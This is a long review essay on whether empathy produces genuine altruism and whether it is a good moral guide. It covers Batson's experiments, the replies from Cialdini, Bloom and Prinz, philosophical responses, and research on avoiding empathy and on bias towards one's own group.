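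The analysis is weaker evidence against Batson's view than it looks. Participants only said how much they would help, and never had to do it. Cialdini and colleagues answer, fairly, that their data reproduce Batson's usual findings until they add oneness to the analysis. But the circles and the word "we", which they used to measure oneness, measure how close a relationship is at least as well as they measure merging. People have duties to their friends and siblings and expect favours back, so closeness would predict offers of help even if nobody felt merged with anyone. Participants also rated their concern after saying how much they would help, and half of them rated oneness afterwards too. A student who has just offered to raise someone's children may well conclude that the two of them are close. Finally, people in greater need aroused more concern but no more oneness, so oneness can't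 explain why participants offered more demanding help when the need was greater.

Batson and five colleagues replied in the same year with *Is Empathy-Induced Helping Due to Self-Other Merging?* In two experiments, they used instructions to vary participants' concern for a student in need, who attended either the participants' own university or a rival one. Concern led to helping in both cases, and measures of merging did not explain this effect. Maner, Cialdini and colleagues answered in 2002 with a paper subtitled "Still No Evidence for Altruism". Their experiment also varied perspective-taking, but concern no longer predicted helping once they allowed for oneness and negative feelings.

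The philosopher Joshua May doubts that merging of self and other could explain helping, regardless of the data. Miyazono and Inarimori describe three things he thinks merging might mean when David makes Maria a cup of tea. David might believe that he exists in two bodies at once, which is absurd. It might be indeterminate for David whether he and Maria are the same person, but then it is hard to see why he gets up to make *her* a cup of tea. Or he might believe that some of his qualities are in her, which gives him no reason to help unless he already cares about her.

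Miyazono and Inarimori find this reading uncharitable. They suggest that David comes to think of himself and Maria as "we", and helps because her trouble is bad for *us*. They call such help altruistic at the level of the individual and egoistic at the level of the group. People do at least recognisably help in this way. But Miyazono and Inarimori concede a lot to Batson, since on their account David still knows that Maria is someone else and is not acting for his own individual benefit.

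### How firm is the evidence?

Most of these results come from small experiments on students. McAuliffe and colleagues' data include nine comparisons from Toi and Batson's Carol study and later experiments by Batson, with only 20 to 54 people in each group. Experimenters often split such groups again to vary something else, such as how easily people could leave. In eight of the nine comparisons, imagining the victim's feelings rather than staying objective raised concern by more than a standard deviation, well above the average across all the studies. Batson may have been unusually good at arousing concern. Small experiments also tend to produce exaggerated effects, because only large effects reach statistical significance in them.

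Participants may also have guessed what the experimenter wanted. The purpose is easy to guess when someone is told to imagine a victim's feelings, then rates her own sympathy and then is asked to help. An experiment that Coke, Batson and McDavis published in 1978 provides some evidence against this explanation. Participants took a dummy capsule before hearing about the orphaned family. Some believed it would relax them and others that it would arouse them. Among those who then imagined the young woman's feelings, the ones who expected arousal helped less, probably because they blamed the capsule for what they felt. Both groups had the same instruction, so guessing its purpose would not explain the difference.

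Another problem, as McCullough (2019) explains in *Empathy*, is that the instruction to stay objective accounts for most of the difference in concern. Researchers cannot detect this without an uninstructed group. The problem especially affects the guilt studies, where "low concern" participants may have taken an excuse because the experimenter had just told them to stay detached, which is a kind of permission. The finding that concerned people ignore excuses might then describe people who have not been told to stay detached.

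*Digital Altruists* (2018), by William McAuliffe and three colleagues, was a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers published their plan before collecting data. It was much larger than the early experiments, with 166 people in the uninstructed group alone. Participants met the person in need over the internet and could write to offer support. Concern for that person predicted how good the support was, and self-other overlap did not explain the link. This result favours Batson over Cialdini, though it shows only an association, and participants did not have to give up much to help.

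Recent attempts to *cause* helping by arousing concern have been less successful. In *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024) repeated the 1986 experiment with the lonely young woman. Apparently referring to this replication, Yamamoto and Hashimoto (2025) report in *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* that the perspective-taking instructions did not work as intended and the original result did not reappear. In three experiments described in *Empathy and Prosocial Learning*, 1,188 participants learned by trial and error how to benefit real people in need, and manipulating their empathy made no difference to how well they learned.

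Yamamoto and Hashimoto tried to arouse concern without instructions. Each of their 200 Japanese participants earned ¥500 and learned that a partner had earned the same amount and either kept it or lost ¥400 of it. Participants then chose how to split some new money, and half of them could see what the partner would get only if they asked. The researchers expected people to ask more often, and give more, when the partner had been unlucky. But 38% asked when the partner had lost money and 40% when the partner had not, and giving did not reliably change. Participants also reported no more concern for the unlucky partner, so the experiment did not test the effect of concern. Together with the failed instructions, this suggests that experimenters cannot reliably produce concern, which Batson's method requires them to do.

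### What philosophers make of the experiments

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, in *Unto Others* (1998), conclude that the experiments do not refute egoism. An egoist can always propose a subtler benefit to the helper, and they doubt that Batson has ruled them all out. They still think altruism exists, because natural selection would have favored it in parents. A parent who helps a child only to relieve a bad feeling will help only when the feeling arises and helping is the way to end it. A parent who also wants the child to do well has a second reason to help, and so is less likely to fail to do so.

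Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder (2010) are unconvinced by the evolutionary argument but find the experiments more persuasive. Their chapter "Altruism" credits Batson with showing that psychologists can make progress on a question philosophers had argued over for centuries, and with making some popular versions of egoism hard to believe. But they do not think he has settled the question, partly because people who feel concern for someone may have beliefs about their own future guilt or distress that the experiments did not change.

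May is more favourable to Batson. In a 2011 paper on "relational desires" he argues that one of Sober and Wilson's best alternatives is not egoistic. A wish that *I* should help *her* mentions me, but it is also about her, and an egoistic explanation needs a wish that is ultimately only about oneself. If May is right, egoists have fewer explanations left. Guilt remains the most serious, since a wish to avoid feeling guilty is plainly about oneself and experimenters have not yet found an excuse for not helping that concerned people accept.

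## The case against empathy as a moral guide

Batson's critics doubt that David helps Maria for her own sake. Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jesse Prinz object instead to relying on empathy when we want to do right. They mean affective empathy, or feeling what another person feels, not the concern that Batson studies. Bloom accepts that affective empathy makes us kinder to the person we feel it for.

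Bloom objects only to using empathy to decide what is right. In *Against Empathy* (2014), which he followed with a book of the same title in 2016, he uses the word in what he calls its most common sense, putting yourself in someone's shoes and feeling her pain. He does not object to cognitive empathy, which he regards as a kind of intelligence that a torturer can use as well as a therapist. He even likes affective empathy as a source of pleasure, and says in a talk published by Carnegie Council as *Against Empathy* (2016) that it accounts for much of the fun of novels, sport and watching fireworks with a child.

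### Bloom's spotlight

Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight because it makes one person vivid and leaves everyone else in the dark. We are biased towards feeling more empathy for people who are attractive or who resemble us. Other people can also influence whom we empathize with, as when a politician who wants a war tells stories about the enemy's victims.

Empathy is also insensitive to numbers. Bloom cites the psychologist Paul Slovic, who noticed that American networks gave 18 times more coverage to Natalee Holloway, who went missing on holiday in Aruba in 2005, than to the crisis in Darfur, which killed at least tens of thousands of people. Mass shootings, Bloom says, account for about 0.1% of American homicides but get a far larger share of the attention. These comparisons show that public attention doesn't follow the number of deaths, but empathy may not be the reason, since editors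 also choose stories because they are unusual or easy to film.

Bloom's clearest example is a hypothetical vaccine programme that saves many children but makes one girl sick, and she dies. People can feel for the girl and her family but not for the children who would have died without the vaccine, because nobody knows who they are, so the programme closes. Bloom thinks something similar happened in Massachusetts in the 1980s, when the state ended a temporary release scheme for prisoners after one of them, Willie Horton, committed an assault and a rape while he was out. According to Bloom, analyses suggested even then that the scheme was reducing such crimes overall. The example depends on these analyses, which he doesn't name in the talk.

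Even in the vaccine case, the problem may be guilt rather than empathy. When an audience member asked about childhood immunisation, Bloom recalled Benjamin Franklin's remark that parents feel worse if a vaccine they chose makes their child ill than if the child catches the disease, because in the second case they didn't cause the illness.

Set out step by step, Bloom's argument runs roughly as follows:

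1. Sharing a person's feelings makes us care more about that person and more willing to help. (Empirical)
2. We can share the feelings of only one or two people at a time, and we do it more readily with people who are near, similar or attractive. (Empirical)
3. Suffering matters just as much when the sufferer is distant, different or one of many. (Moral)
4. Compassion, joined to reasoning about consequences, can move us to help without these faults, or with less of them. (Empirical)
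5. So we should decide whom to help by compassion and reasoning, and not by affective empathy.

Premise 3 is compatible with special duties to family and friends, but someone who takes those duties seriously will object less to empathy's partiality. The argument depends most on premise 4. Without it, Bloom has shown only that empathy is a flawed guide, and people may have no better one.

### Prinz's case for anger and guilt

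In *Against Empathy*, Prinz (2011) still bases moral judgment on emotion. He is a *sentimentalist*, someone who thinks that judging an act wrong consists in feeling blame about it. But he thinks this feeling is anger, disgust or contempt, which people can have without sharing anyone else's emotion.

Prinz argues that moral judgement does not require empathy. A robbery victim may feel vulnerable and despairing, while an onlooker who condemns the robber feels angry. The victim may be angry too, but someone whose pocket has been picked may not have noticed yet, so the onlooker has no anger to share. People also condemn tax evasion without picturing anybody who suffers from it. By definition, these cases could not occur if moral judgement required empathy, and it is easy to confirm empirically that they do. Prinz's argument therefore looks sound for single judgements.

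The philosopher Michael Slote has a version of this view that avoids these examples. He thinks to disapprove of someone is to feel a *lack* of empathy with their motives. Prinz answers that we also fail to empathise with people whose tastes differ from ours, but we don't blame them for their tastes.

Prinz makes the empirical claim that children can learn morality without empathy, in reply to defenders of empathy who say that adults condemn theft on sight only because they once felt a victim's distress. A child whose parents punish her for hitting someone feels fear, sadness or shame, and she also copies the adults' outrage. If that is enough to teach her that hitting is wrong, moral development does not require empathy. Psychopaths lack empathy and often have a poor grasp of morality, but their lack of empathy may not be the cause. Prinz points out that they also feel unusually little fear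 and sadness, so punishment would not teach them much.

This premise is harder to test, because Prinz would need people who never had much empathy and still acquired a moral sense. He suggests that some autistic people may be an example. In a 1995 study, autistic children showed moral competence, but they also responded normally to distressing photographs. In a 2007 study, autistic participants scored lower than others on six empathy scales and higher on personal distress. Prinz infers that the children in the first study may have been upset by the photographs without thinking that the people in them were suffering. This is a guess, because it uses one group's scores to explain another group's reactions. Bloom adds that children between one and three show plenty of kindness and concern, while empathy in his sense develops late and unreliably. *From ape empathy to human morality?* defends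 the opposing view as "a live possibility", at least for some forms of morality.

Prinz concedes that empathy sometimes helps us notice harm. If David makes a joke and Maria winces, sharing her hurt may make him regret it. But he could also regret it because she told him it hurt. Her hurt also does not prove that he did anything wrong, since people sometimes take offence because their own values are mistaken.

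Prinz makes two empirical claims about motivation. The first is that guilt, anger and pride lead people to act even where empathy is unlikely, as when members of a majority take up a minority's cause. If so, moral motivation does not require empathy. The second is that empathy moves people only when helping requires little sacrifice. This is doubtful, because Batson's participants volunteered to take electric shocks. Prinz replies, much as Cialdini did, that Batson never ruled out a combination of guilt and reward as the explanation.

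His second claim also undermines the rest of his case. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, point out that if empathy hardly motivates anyone, it can't do much harm by motivating people to favour those close to them. They think the better objection, which Bloom makes, is that empathy leads us astray *because* it motivates us.

Prinz's argument that empathy is harmful then has three premises:

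1. Empathy links two individuals and probably serves to align feelings in close relationships, so it is partial by nature. (Empirical)
2. Anger and guilt can be about a kind of act, such as genocide, whoever the victims are. (Empirical)
3. A wrong done to strangers far away deserves the same condemnation as one done nearby. (Moral)

He concludes that we would do better to cultivate outrage at injustice and pleasure in charity than empathy. He grants that anger can turn into aggression and that people feel all these emotions more strongly about things near them. He suggests that anger may get this bias from empathy, but he gives no evidence, and the bias could have other causes. For example, a burglary on your own street can make you angrier than one across the country because you might be next.

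One of his examples also weakens his case. He shows that people can have strong moral motives without empathy by citing conservatives whose disgust led them to campaign against gay marriage. But anyone who thinks those campaigners were wrong will not want more disgust in place of empathy, and may think that some empathy with gay couples would have helped.

### Does Bloom win by definition?

Many readers feel that Bloom has picked the worst possible meaning of "empathy". A psychiatrist in the Carnegie Council audience told Bloom that empathy had been a foundation of his own work for 50 years, and that he and his students don't necessarily feel a patient's pain but begin to understand it.

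In her reply to Bloom's 2014 essay, LaFrance objects that he leaves out perspective-taking. She cites an experiment in which Denis Regan and Judith Totten had women undergraduates watch a video of two people getting acquainted. Some students simply observed one of the two, while others were asked to empathise with her and picture how the conversation felt to her. People usually attribute too much of someone else's behaviour to personality and too little to circumstances, and the students who empathised made this mistake less. This doesn't show that sharing feelings helped, because the instruction asked students to imagine a situation and a feeling together, so Bloom could attribute the benefit to cognitive empathy.

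Bloom replies to this kind of objection that he doesn't care about the word. Many people believe that feeling others' suffering is at the core of morality, and he thinks that belief is false whatever we call the feeling. He wrote in 2014 that most discussion of empathy and morality is about the emotional side, so he is attacking a view that people do defend. Prinz is likewise content to let people use the word "empathy" for concern if they insist that concern is real empathy. He thinks well of concern but denies that moral judgement depends on it, because people often feel concern for someone only after judging that somebody else has wronged her.

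This is a fair reply to the charge of winning by definition, but a narrow definition also restricts which evidence Bloom and Prinz can use. Both cite an experiment by Batson in which people who imagined a sick child's feelings became willing to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children in greater need. The experiment concerns empathy in Batson's sense, which Prinz (2011) sets aside in *Is empathy necessary for morality* and would rather call "concern". The result is therefore at least as much a problem for concern, which both men prefer, as it is for shared feeling. Persson and Savulescu make the same point more generally. They think that compassion also favours people we know and single individuals over anonymous masses, and they suspect that this is because compassion comes from empathy. If they are right, premise 4 of Bloom's argument is doubtful.

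Persson and Savulescu think Bloom's definition of empathy is wrong in another way. If you see someone hit her thumb with a hammer, you imagine her pain but don't feel it in your own thumb. People can choose to imagine things, so they may have more control over empathy than his definition suggests.

### Unnecessary, insufficient or harmful

Critics of empathy often move between three claims that need different evidence.

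A critic can show that empathy is *unnecessary* for something by giving one clear case of that thing without empathy. Prinz gives such cases for moral judgement, and Persson and Savulescu agree that not every moral attitude requires empathy. For example, you can resent being hurt unjustly without empathising with anyone. It is much harder to show that people could become and remain decent without ever having empathy. Bloom argues that low empathy does not predict aggression, and that a lack of self-control, not a lack of empathy, predicts bad behaviour among psychopaths. If so, this is good evidence against the view he attributes to the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, that evil simply *is* an erosion of empathy. But it does not show that people could be decent with no empathy at all, because people with low empathy may still have some, and avoiding harm is not the same as helping. *Why Does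 Empathy Matter for Morality?* (2019) makes a related objection to Prinz, that moral competence involves more than making moral judgements.

The claim that empathy is *insufficient* for good conduct is even easier to prove, since it takes only one person who feels empathy and acts badly or does nothing. Hardly anyone disputes this, and Batson doesn't either. But it gives nobody a reason to avoid empathy, since knowledge is also insufficient for good conduct and is still worth having.

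Bloom's advice depends on the claim that empathy does more harm than good. At the end of his talk he calls empathy "morally corrosive" and says that we are better off without it. His stories about wells, wars and vaccines cannot establish this, because they include only the harm. He would also have to count the times when empathy led someone to sit with a dying stranger or stop teasing a classmate, and then compare the good and harm with what the same people would have done without empathy. Prinz, more carefully, says that he will not try to refute the view that empathy leaves us better off and wants only to "sow some seeds of doubt" about it.

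Schwitzgebel (2017), in *Empathy, Anger and Richness of Life*, observes that Bloom's case is mainly practical and less absolute than his slogans suggest. Bloom calls empathy the "sugary soda" of morality, best cut out of the diet, but Persson and Savulescu quote a passage from his book in which he accepts that people can use it strategically to motivate good deeds. If so, whether to rely on empathy could depend on the situation. David might be right to feel Maria's fear while he sits with her, but wrong to rely on that feeling if his manager asks him which jobs to cut.

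The comparison also depends on what would replace empathy. Bloom doesn't expect people to get rid of empathy by trying hard, any more than they can get rid of racial bias that way. He would rather have social norms that make it shameful to rely on either. He agrees with Hume that reasoning alone doesn't move anyone to act, and he names compassion, guilt, shame, concern for reputation and a plain wish for a better world as motives that could take empathy's place. Persson and Savulescu doubt that they could, because they think that without empathy we might not care about anyone's welfare, including our own beyond the present moment.

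## The case for empathy as a moral guide

The complaint that empathy favours people who are near or familiar is much older than Bloom. David Hume and Adam Smith both made it in the eighteenth century. They still based their moral theories on sympathy, because they thought people could correct this bias.

### Hume's and Smith's corrections

Hume used "sympathy" to mean the way one person's feelings pass to another, which is close to affective empathy. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he observed that sympathy weakens with distance, while our moral judgements stay fairly steady. A man may feel more affection for his hard-working servant than for Marcus Brutus, but he doesn't conclude that the servant has the finer character. Hume's explanation was that we judge people from a *general point of view*, setting aside what someone does for us and sympathising with the people who actually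 deal with him. He compared this to the way we learn to allow for distance when faraway things look small.

Hume admitted that our feelings often resist correction, and that we then correct only what we say. David's judgements could therefore be fair while he still cared mostly about Maria. Hume's method is also meant for judging character rather than deciding whom to help. Everyone around an official may love him while he harms people he will never meet.

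Smith applied the correction to our own conduct. Suppose David and Maria both want the one remaining job, and David can't help thinking that his mortgage matters more than hers. Smith would have him imagine how the dispute looks to an *impartial spectator*, a third person who knows the facts and has no tie to either of them.

Smith's best-known example suggests that sympathy isn't enough on its own. A humane European who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow would lie awake, but he would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Yet he would be horrified at letting all those people die to save his finger. Smith credits reason and conscience for this, because he thinks benevolence is too weak to explain it. Bloom could agree. But Smith also thought that conscience develops out of sympathy, because we learn to judge ourselves by imagining how other people feel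 about what we do.

### Hoffman on how children learn morality

The American psychologist Martin Hoffman set out a theory of how empathy develops in *Empathy and Moral Development* (2000). A baby who sees another child fall may seek comfort for herself, because she can't yet tell whose distress it is. A toddler offers a crying friend her own teddy bear, and a little later she realises that he would prefer his own. Older children can feel for someone's whole situation, such as a long illness, and eventually for groups of people.

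Hoffman thinks discipline then connects this feeling to right and wrong. When a girl pushes a boy over, a parent can threaten her or point out that he is crying because she pushed him. Hoffman calls the second method *induction*. The girl shares some of the boy's distress and sees that she caused it, so she feels guilty. After enough of these episodes, she feels guilty when she is about to push someone. Later she learns principles of fairness, and they motivate her partly because she connects them with people she has felt for. Hoffman accepts that empathy favours people who are familiar or present, and he expects principles to steady it.

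Prinz's account, in which children learn from punishment and from copying adults' outrage, predicts much of the same behaviour. Most research on induction is also correlational. Parents who explain things patiently may be warmer in other ways, and their children also inherit their genes. A better test would compare explanations about the victim's feelings with equally patient explanations about rules.

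### Slote's ethics of care

Michael Slote makes empathy the standard of right and wrong. In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007), he proposes that an act is wrong if it expresses a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. Slote belongs to the care ethics tradition, which bases morality on caring relationships instead of general principles. According to *Caring animals and care ethics*, care ethicists treat empathy as a core motive for care and think empathy depends on directly perceiving what the other person says and does.

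Slote wants to keep some of empathy's partiality. Most people think it is worse to walk past a drowning child than to withhold a donation that would save a child overseas. Slote argues that this is because a fully empathic person responds more strongly to the child in front of him. Slote can agree with Bloom that the two children's suffering matters equally, while denying that we are equally obliged to help them.

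But people may also empathise more readily with their own race, and Slote does not want to excuse that. He could reply that such empathy is not fully developed, though he would need a reason for saying so. The reason can't be that racial favouritism is wrong, because his theory is supposed to explain *why* it is wrong. He therefore seems to need some standard besides empathy.

### Reflective empathy

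Persson and Savulescu think reason can supply that standard. They accept most of Bloom's criticisms of spontaneous empathy, but they think people can direct their empathy because it is an act of imagination.

The argument begins with a case that involves only one person. If you learn that you will probably be in acute pain this afternoon, you picture it at once and try to avoid it, but you hardly picture pain that is a year away. You can still reason that the later pain will be just as bad when it comes, and then deliberately imagine it until you worry enough to act. A smoker could do this with lung cancer.

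Persson and Savulescu argue that the same method works for other people. Suppose a man's disfigured face puts you off, so you don't think about his suffering. On reflection, you realise that his face makes his pain no less important, and you make an effort to imagine it. For a large group, you imagine one arbitrary member and remind yourself that each of the others is suffering just as much. Your small initial concern motivates you to imagine the suffering, which then increases your concern. They call this "motivational bootstrapping" and expect it to reduce our biases without removing them.

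They give little experimental evidence that it works, and McAuliffe and colleagues' finding that instructions to imagine a victim's feelings hardly raise concern above its usual level is discouraging. But the experiments behind that finding often used victims who attract sympathy anyway, such as the orphaned family, so concern had little room to rise. A fairer test would use people whom participants tend to ignore. Technology might also help people imagine what others feel. *Virtual Reality and Empathy Enhancement*, which defends a similar "reason-guided empathy", calls simulations that put users in another person's body "humbly promising".

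### Unable or unwilling?

Reflective empathy requires people to have some control over what they feel. In *Empathy: A Motivated Account* (2014), Jamil Zaki argues that they do. Empathy sometimes seems automatic, as when a crowd sways along with a tightrope walker, and at other times disappears as soon as the circumstances change. Zaki's explanation is that people have motives both to feel empathy and to avoid it. They avoid it because sharing pain hurts, helping takes time and money, and empathy gets in the way of beating a competitor. They seek it because good moods are pleasant to share, and because it brings them closer to others and makes them look kind.

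People can act on these motives by choosing which situations to enter, shifting their attention or reinterpreting what they see. David could avoid Maria's corridor, keep his eyes on his screen, or decide that she is making a fuss. Zaki cites an experiment by Pancer (1988), who left an unattended charity table in a busy university walkway. People kept further away from the table when it displayed a picture of a suffering child than when it displayed a picture of a healthy one.

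Zaki adds that these motives can be unconscious and can stop empathy before it begins. This makes his theory hard to test, because somebody who unconsciously refuses to empathise looks like somebody who can't. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the incentives and see whether people's choices change.

Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, in *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), did this with two decks of cards. In the basic version, participants chose a deck 40 times and saw a photo of a child refugee after each choice. If they had chosen the empathy deck, they tried to feel what the child was feeling and wrote a sentence about it. If they had chosen the other deck, they wrote a sentence about the child's age and gender. Nobody asked them to help or give money. Across 11 studies with 1,204 participants, people chose empathy about 36% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.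 Several versions tested why:

| Version | Share of choices for empathy, or for more of it |
|---|---|
| Refugee photos, basic version (two studies) | 33%, 26% |
| Angry faces, with both decks asking for three emotion words | 41% |
| Happy faces (three studies) | 34%, 34%, 38% |
| Empathising for 10 seconds instead of 3 | 38% |
| After hearing they were only average at empathy (two studies) | 22%, 33% |
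| After hearing they were very good at empathy (two studies) | 48%, 51% |

People avoided sharing happiness too, so they were not just protecting themselves from pain. They rated the empathy deck as harder work, and those who felt they were bad at empathizing chose it less often. In one study of hypothetical choices about pay, participants needed an average of 39 cents extra to find the empathy deck as attractive as the other one.

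The last two rows of the table come from experiments that made empathy seem easier. After participants had practiced, the researchers gave them invented scores. Some heard that they were better than 95% of people at empathy but better than only 50% at describing, and others heard the reverse. Those who thought they were good at empathy stopped avoiding it. Cameron and colleagues conclude that people avoid empathy because it takes mental effort.

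But the scores also changed how good participants thought they were at describing, and nobody received neutral scores. Some may have chosen empathy because they now thought they were bad at describing. Even those who believed they were excellent at empathy only came to show no preference between the decks.

Moche, Noryd and colleagues (2025), in *To empathize with a group or an individual?*, also found that the alternative to empathy matters. Their 296 American participants chose to empathise rather than describe 34% of the time for photos of one person and 53% for photos of groups. The 53% is barely above half, and the test statistic printed for it doesn't match the p-value. Participants found it about equally hard to empathise with one person or a group, but found groups harder to describe. So people may avoid empathy mainly when they have something easier to do.

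Smaller studies have not always found avoidance. In Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, the 24 healthy participants chose to share children's feelings 52% of the time. They did avoid judging another person's emotional reaction instead of their own, choosing that task 40% of the time. In another study of brain damage, *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (2026), people's ratings of effort did not predict their choices. These studies had too few participants to overturn Cameron's results, but they make mental effort a less certain explanation for avoidance. Cameron and colleagues also report that participants preferred empathy in a supplementary study that described events in words. David knows Maria and why she is crying, so his situation is closer to reading those descriptions than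 to looking at a stranger's face.

*Empathy at the Gates* (2022) argues that it may be too early to discard empathy as a moral guide if its biases come from incentives. This is a reasonable hope, but the card experiments don't establish it, because they measure whether people are willing to try to empathize. Someone who is willing may still be unable to feel for a thousand people at once.

Motives can also direct empathy towards whoever is useful to us. In *Absence and Presence of Human Interaction*, lonely participants expected more social support from the people they chose to empathise with than other participants did, though they found empathy just as taxing. People can control their empathy in Zaki's sense without controlling it in the way Persson and Savulescu want. Compassion, Bloom's alternative, may have the same problem, since Neuroscience News' *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion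 for Others* reports that people can find it mentally taxing and avoid it too.

### If reason directs empathy, what does empathy add?

If David has to use reason to decide whose suffering to imagine, he must already know who needs help. It seems he could help them without imagining their suffering.

Persson and Savulescu answer that knowing what to do doesn't make people do it. They grant Bloom may be right that policies are best devised without empathy, but they doubt that people would be as motivated to carry them out without it. Anyone can see that accepting some pain today is better than suffering much worse pain next week. Sticking to that policy is harder when today's pain is an hour away, and imagining next week's pain can help.

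People sometimes help without empathising. You might pull a stranger out of the path of a bus before you have had time to imagine anything. Persson and Savulescu suggest that this is a habit, built up by empathising in the past. But the same could be said of any example of help without empathy, so it is weak evidence that empathy is necessary. Oster's participants with strong personal norms kept helping when they could easily leave, which suggests that a sense of duty can also motivate people to help. The anger that Prinz recommends is less useful when nobody is to blame, as with an earthquake or a congenital disability. Empathy is therefore a useful motive and sometimes a better one than anger, but nobody has shown that it is necessary.

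Empathy might also tell us what other people need. *Procedural Moral Enhancement* draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a good moral judge needs "sympathetic knowledge", meaning the ability to understand and appreciate the interests at stake. Someone deciding whether torture is ever justified should have some idea of what it is like. But this kind of understanding is mostly cognitive empathy, which Bloom does not want to give up.

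Affective empathy adds knowledge only if sharing people's feelings helps us understand them. Murphy and Lilienfeld found that people who report a lot of affective empathy are hardly any better at reading others. Persson and Savulescu point out that someone born unable to feel pain can't properly imagine another person's, but this shows that we need to have felt pain at some time, not that we need to share it now. David would usually learn more by asking Maria what she needs. But her distress might prompt him to ask, and Prinz accepts that empathy can help people notice harm.

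Another answer, from Slote, is that respecting people involves empathising with their point of view. If David works out that Maria should take a job in another city, he may be right about the salary and still treat her as a problem to solve. But he can respect her without sharing her feelings, by asking what she wants and accepting her answer. Sharing her feelings might even make him less respectful, if he found her fear so hard to bear that he pushed her into the first job available.

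When Maria has bad news, she may want her friend David to be upset too, and efficient help from someone who felt nothing would not replace that. Empathy is valuable here because it is part of their friendship, not because it helps David decide what to do. This gives him no reason to rely on it when choosing between Maria and a stranger.

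## Does empathy favour one's own group?

Suppose that David feels for Maria but feels very little for a man from a rival firm who has also lost his job. Researchers call this difference *parochial empathy* or *intergroup empathy bias*, and they disagree about its source. Empathy may be weaker towards outsiders. Or David may dislike the rival firm, and might treat the man just as coldly if he ignored his feelings and reasoned about whom to help. Yalçın (2023), in *Locating the Bias in Empathy*, distinguishes an "inherent bias" account, on which partiality is part of empathy, from accounts on which people's attitudes and goals make their empathy partial.

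If partiality is part of empathy, Bloom is right that people who want to be fair should rely less on empathy. But if partiality comes from dislike, fear or unfamiliarity, relying less on empathy would leave those causes in place.

### Watching a rival in pain

In 2010, Grit Hein and colleagues scanned football fans while they watched a fan of their own team, or of a rival team, receive painful shocks. The fans could then take on some of the pain to spare the other person. According to *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy*, the left anterior insula responded more to a fellow fan's pain, and this response was associated with being more willing to share a fellow fan's pain than a rival's. When a rival was in pain, activity was higher in the right ventral striatum, a region researchers associate with pleasure, including pleasure at someone else's misfortune.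 Fans who showed more of this activity were less likely to help the rival.

So the fans who refused to help a rival may have been enjoying his pain as well as failing to share it, which looks more like hostility than a limit on empathy. But activity in the ventral striatum does not prove enjoyment, for the same reason that activity in the insula does not prove that someone shares a feeling.

Race has similar effects. *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias* describes an experiment in which Chinese and Caucasian participants watched a needle or a cotton swab touch people's faces. The needle increased activity in part of the anterior cingulate only when the face belonged to the participant's own racial group. However, the response also depends on beliefs unrelated to groups. According to *Empathic Neural Responses Predict Group Allegiance*, it is weaker when observers think the person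 in pain has behaved unfairly in an economic game or is being paid a lot to endure it. People may therefore respond less to outsiders because they think worse of them.

Čolić (2023) reviewed the research in *Intergroup Empathy* and found that most of the evidence for a bias towards one's own group came from brain studies of physical pain. All of these studies found the bias in neural responses, but often not in what participants said or did. The few researchers who discussed this mismatch usually assumed that participants were hiding their bias to look good.

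Čolić therefore ran four experiments on football fans, who have little reason to hide their dislike of a rival. The fans showed no bias when they judged pain without any context or pain from an everyday misfortune. They became biased only when the pain came from foul play in a football match. This is some of the best evidence that bias depends on circumstances, because the groups stayed the same and only the setting changed. The experiments without context are less conclusive, since a fan can judge that a needle hurts without feeling anything for the person.

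Fear may also reduce empathy for another group, even if the fear has nothing to do with that group. In *The Impact of Incidental Fear on Empathy Towards In-Group and Out-Group Pain*, participants showed less concern for members of another racial group only after looking at alarming pictures.

People can empathise more with their own group even without a history of conflict. *Empathy During Crises* cites studies that found this bias between groups that researchers had created at random. When groups compete, people can even feel good about outsiders' pain and bad about their good fortune, as Cikara, Bruneau and Saxe discussed in a 2011 review of failures of empathy between groups.

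### The gap and what it predicts

A person who feels a lot for everyone and a person who feels a lot only for her own side can get the same score on a general empathy questionnaire. In *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017) proposed that the difference between a person's empathy for insiders and for outsiders would predict behaviour better than the general score. They studied Americans' attitudes to Arabs, Hungarians' attitudes to refugees and Greeks' attitudes to Germans.

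The 84 participants in the American experiment believed they were joining a team of English speakers in a puzzle contest against a team of Arabic speakers. Before the contest, they read descriptions of 16 events, half good and half bad, that had supposedly happened to members of the two teams, such as coming down with a serious illness. They rated how good and how bad each event made them feel. Later they could solve up to 20 extra puzzles, each earning ten cents for the Arab Red Crescent Society. A week later, 68 of them said what share of American visas should go to Arabs, and divided a bonus between victims of the Boston Marathon bombing and civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen.

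Bruneau and colleagues found that participants had slightly more empathy for Americans than for Arabs, with average scores of 80.7 and 78.3, a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. Most felt nearly as bad for a sick Arab as for a sick American, although they identified much more strongly with Americans, by an average of 1.33 standard deviations. But participants with a larger empathy gap did less for Arabs on all three measures, with correlations above 0.24.

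In all three countries, people who felt more empathy for outsiders were more willing to help them, and people who felt more for their own group were less willing to help outsiders, even after the researchers controlled for general empathic concern. The studies didn't randomly assign anyone to feel more for their own group, so they don't show that caring more about one's own group makes a person harsher to others. People who report strong feelings for one group tend to report them for others too, so the analysis compares people who feel equally for outsiders and differ only in how much they feel for insiders. Among these people, those who feel more for insiders are by definition more partial to their own group, and that partiality could come from a prior dislike of the other group.

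The same amount of empathy may also lead to less help for an outsider. *Empathy-motivated helping* (2006) reports two laboratory experiments in which empathy increased people's intention to help more strongly when the other person belonged to their own group. The first used cultural groups and the second, groups created in the laboratory. However, in Batson's reply to Cialdini, concern led to helping even when the student in need went to a rival university.

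Miyazono and Inarimori's theory would explain why group membership matters, since a "we" should form more easily between people who already share a group. But someone can also form a new "we" with a stranger, so the theory does not imply that strangers must remain outsiders. Batson's Elaine experiment made use of partiality by telling some participants that Elaine resembled them, to arouse their concern for her.

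### Do caring people make fiercer partisans?

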